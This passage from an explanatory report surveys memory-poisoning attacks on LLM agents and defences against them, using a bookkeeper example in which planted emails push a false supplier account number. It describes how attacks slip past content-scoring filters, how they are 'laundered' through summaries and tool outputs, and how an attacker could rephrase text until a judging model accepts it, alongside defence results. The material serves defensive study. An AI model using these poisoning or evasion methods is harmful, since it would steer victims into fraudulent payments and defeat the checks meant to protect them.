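The software saves the memory if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1 and a fact has a score of 0. Origin ranges from 1 for the user's own statements, through 0.5 for a client's email, down to 0.2 for untrusted email. The formulas make it possible to check what would happen to messages about the printing company, assuming that the model assigns the recommended scores:

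| Candidate memory | Type | Origin | Vulnerability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction from an untrusted sender | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.80 | Rejected |
| An instruction from a client | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | Saved, if useful |
| A false fact from an untrusted sender | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.00 | Saved, if useful |

A false fact gets a vulnerability of zero whoever sent it. If the model rates the fact essential, it also passes the usefulness test even with the lowest possible trust score, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. This may help explain why S₂ let through so much. Even with GPT-5.4-mini, the model S₂ helped most, its lowest rate for any agent was 71%.

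The strictest policy, S₃, uses a seven-point checklist that asks, among other things, whether the text contradicts other memories and whether anyone could verify its claim. A second model then looks for signs that the text has manipulated the first. On average, S₃ let through 15% of the planted texts with three of the models but 77% with the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the retrieval screen brought the end-to-end attack success rate below 12% with the three stronger models and to about 20% with Llama. The drop from 60% somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because the 60% counts only retrieved memories.

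The defence made the agents only slightly less useful. With A-MEM, the score for matching the reference answers fell by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 in most configurations, and the agents chose tools almost as well as before. Performance fell more with Llama because it also rejected legitimate memories. However, the utility tests covered only one simulated working week, and Torres and colleagues chose the weights in the formulas by intuition. They also tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence. An attacker who did could rephrase the text until the judging model accepted it, as Das and colleagues do automatically by testing variants of an email and refining the best ones.

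#### Letting code decide by origin

Louck compared five approaches on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacks included three ways of hiding where a text came from, which Louck calls laundering: the agent rewrites it as its own note, a trusted tool repeats it, or several planted items seem to confirm each other.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions authorised |
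|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Following links between entries | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Single-session labels | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Labels fixed to the origin | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The table makes the comparison look more even than it is. The row for single-session labels is a stand-in for systems like CaMeL and FIDES, neither of which Louck ran. The stand-in assumes that memory is clean, so its failure follows from that assumption. The legitimate actions in the last column all had support from independent trusted sources. Without such support, Louck's system acts on outside information only after the user confirms it. Because all the legitimate actions had this support, Louck can report no loss of usefulness, while Piet and colleagues' defences left an email assistant completing as few as 51% of normal tasks. Das and colleagues likewise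 found that how much a defence reduces usefulness varies widely with the mix of tasks.

Tuning can't fix content scoring's poor performance. In a smaller test, Louck varied the suspicion threshold at which a judging model blocked a memory. Stopping every laundered attack required blocking every legitimate action, and a threshold that blocked no legitimate actions let through 25.9% of the attacks. The check on origin is also much faster, taking about a millionth of a second compared with about two seconds for a call to a judging model.

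Jiang and colleagues report that no attacks succeeded in Das and colleagues' email benchmark when language models operated the confirmation gate. They also give a machine-checked proof, written in Lean, that stored outside text can reach a sensitive tool only through that gate. The proof does not establish that the gate's decisions are correct. In the benchmark, the attacker has to get an unfamiliar email address into the sending tool, and a verifier can notice that nothing in the user's request calls for that address. A new account number on a genuine-looking invoice would be harder to judge.

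### Lost and forged labels

A defence based on origin depends on complete and accurate records. Xu and colleagues tested this by removing or falsifying some of them. When 20% of the provenance records were missing, no attack succeeded, because the system treats an unlabelled memory as unknown and therefore untrusted, but the share of legitimate actions that went through fell to 81.4%. False records let some attacks through. When 10% of confirmations were false, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when the system wrongly rated 10% of actions as less risky, 11.2% did.

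Labels can also fade when a model has to estimate what influenced what. MemLineage gives each link between entries a strength and ignores links below a threshold. In one of Ouyang and Hou's test schedules, the first summary has a link of strength 0.9, and each further round of summarising multiplies this by 0.7:

strength after K rounds = 0.9 × 0.7ᴷ⁻¹

The strength is about 0.31 after four rounds and about 0.22 after five. With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth summary would lose its connection to the stranger's email and look trusted. A lower threshold keeps the connection but also marks more harmless memories as untrusted. Louck avoids the estimate by assuming that anything a model or tool produces depends on everything it received.

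Ordinary integration mistakes probably cause the loss of source labels more often than forgery does. In Zep, these labels pass from a document to the facts derived from it only if the developer adds the document through a particular function. Labels on ordinary chat messages don't carry over. If a developer assumes otherwise, the memory will work normally but the labels will be missing. Zep suggests testing this by adding a labelled item, checking that the label appears on what the store derives from it, and confirming that a filter excludes it.

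### Tired approvers

Asking for confirmation leaves the decision to a person, and people who see many similar requests stop reading them. Costa and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer deterministic checks. *Always-On Agents* describes a slower version of this problem, in which routine interactions weaken the limits on what an agent does without asking, even without an attacker.

To limit the number of confirmation requests, a well-designed system asks only when an action is consequential and the evidence supporting it is too weak. A payment to an account already in the supplier record might need just the firm's normal approval, while a new account would trigger a separate, more prominent question. The question should also show where the account number came from. A bookkeeper is likely to approve "Pay €1,200 to the printing company?" quickly, but has a reason to stop if the question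 adds, "This account number comes from an email received on 3 June and differs from your supplier record."

Jiang and colleagues propose that once enough users have confirmed an entry for a given tool, others can use the entry without confirming it themselves. This could work for a fact that many people can check, such as how to configure a popular program. It would help little with the printing company's account number, which few other users of the system would know.

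None of these evaluations measured how real users respond after months of approval requests. Xu and colleagues note that their tests leave out approval fatigue, and Louck's tests counted a confirmation as a one-time step. The near-zero attack rates for designs that rely on human approval are therefore best read as the rates for an attentive user.

### False facts that trigger no action

Defences that decide by origin act only when the model requests something sensitive, so they don't stop the assistant from giving the bookkeeper a false account number in an answer. Louck reports that such influence on answers remained high under every defence tested, including the one with labels fixed to the origin.

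The label can still help if the application shows it. For example, the application could answer, "An email from an unverified sender gives 4471, and your supplier record gives 2210." The bookkeeper still has to decide which is right, but the answer no longer looks more certain than it is. When a question has an authoritative source, such as the supplier record, the application can answer from that source alone.

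A statement with a trusted label can still be false. Jiang and colleagues state that trust in their system means origin and authorisation, not factual correctness. If the bookkeeper misreads a letter and types the wrong number, the note will still have the highest trust level a user can give it. The lowest-trust rule prevents a stranger's text from gaining the bookkeeper's authority, but firms still need to check for the bookkeeper's own mistakes as they did before they had AI assistants.

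### Audit, rollback and expiry

Since some false entries will get through, the firm also needs a way to find them and limit their effects. Microsoft's guide for developers recommends logging every creation, reading, change and deletion of a memory, with its origin and the identity responsible, and tracking where each memory has spread. These logs take up storage and can accumulate private information, so Zep advises recording identifiers and decisions without copying the memory's text. Louck links the log entries cryptographically so that later tampering can be detected. Removing this log had no effect on attack rates or usefulness in the experiments, which fits its purpose of supporting later investigation.

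Rollback returns the memory to a state from before the false entry, and it involves more than deleting a line. Suppose the bookkeeper discovers in August that a note from June contains a false account number:

1. Find the note, the email it came from and the time of the write.
2. Follow the links to every summary and procedure that the assistant derived from it, and block them from retrieval.
3. Restore any genuine entry that the false one replaced.
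4. Rebuild the affected summaries from their remaining sources.
5. Check every payment the assistant prepared in the meantime, because restoring the memory does not return the money.

Zep supports parts of this. It links derived facts to their source material, and an administrator can exclude affected entries by changing a label before deciding whether to delete them. The links may not cover the other copies described in the previous section, such as a colleague's saved procedure. Restoring the whole store from a June backup would be simpler but would lose two months of genuine notes.

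Researchers have paid little attention to rolling back stored memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* lists rollback as one of five requirements for governing memory, along with write authorisation, visible provenance, restricted retrieval and verified forgetting. But *Always-On Agents* found that fewer than 10% of the works it classified addressed rollback, even in the most recent year.

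Expiry limits the damage from harmful entries that nobody discovers. Suppose a retrieved note has a 10% chance of causing harm each time a monthly bill arrives. By the earlier formula for repeated sessions, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 72% over a year, but only 27% if the note expires after three months. Genuine notes expire too, so a short limit makes most sense for unconfirmed outside claims, while preferences that the bookkeeper stated directly can last much longer. If the assistant summarises an old note and the summary starts a new three-month period, a false claim can last indefinitely. A derived entry should therefore take the earliest expiry date among its sources, just as it takes their lowest level of trust.
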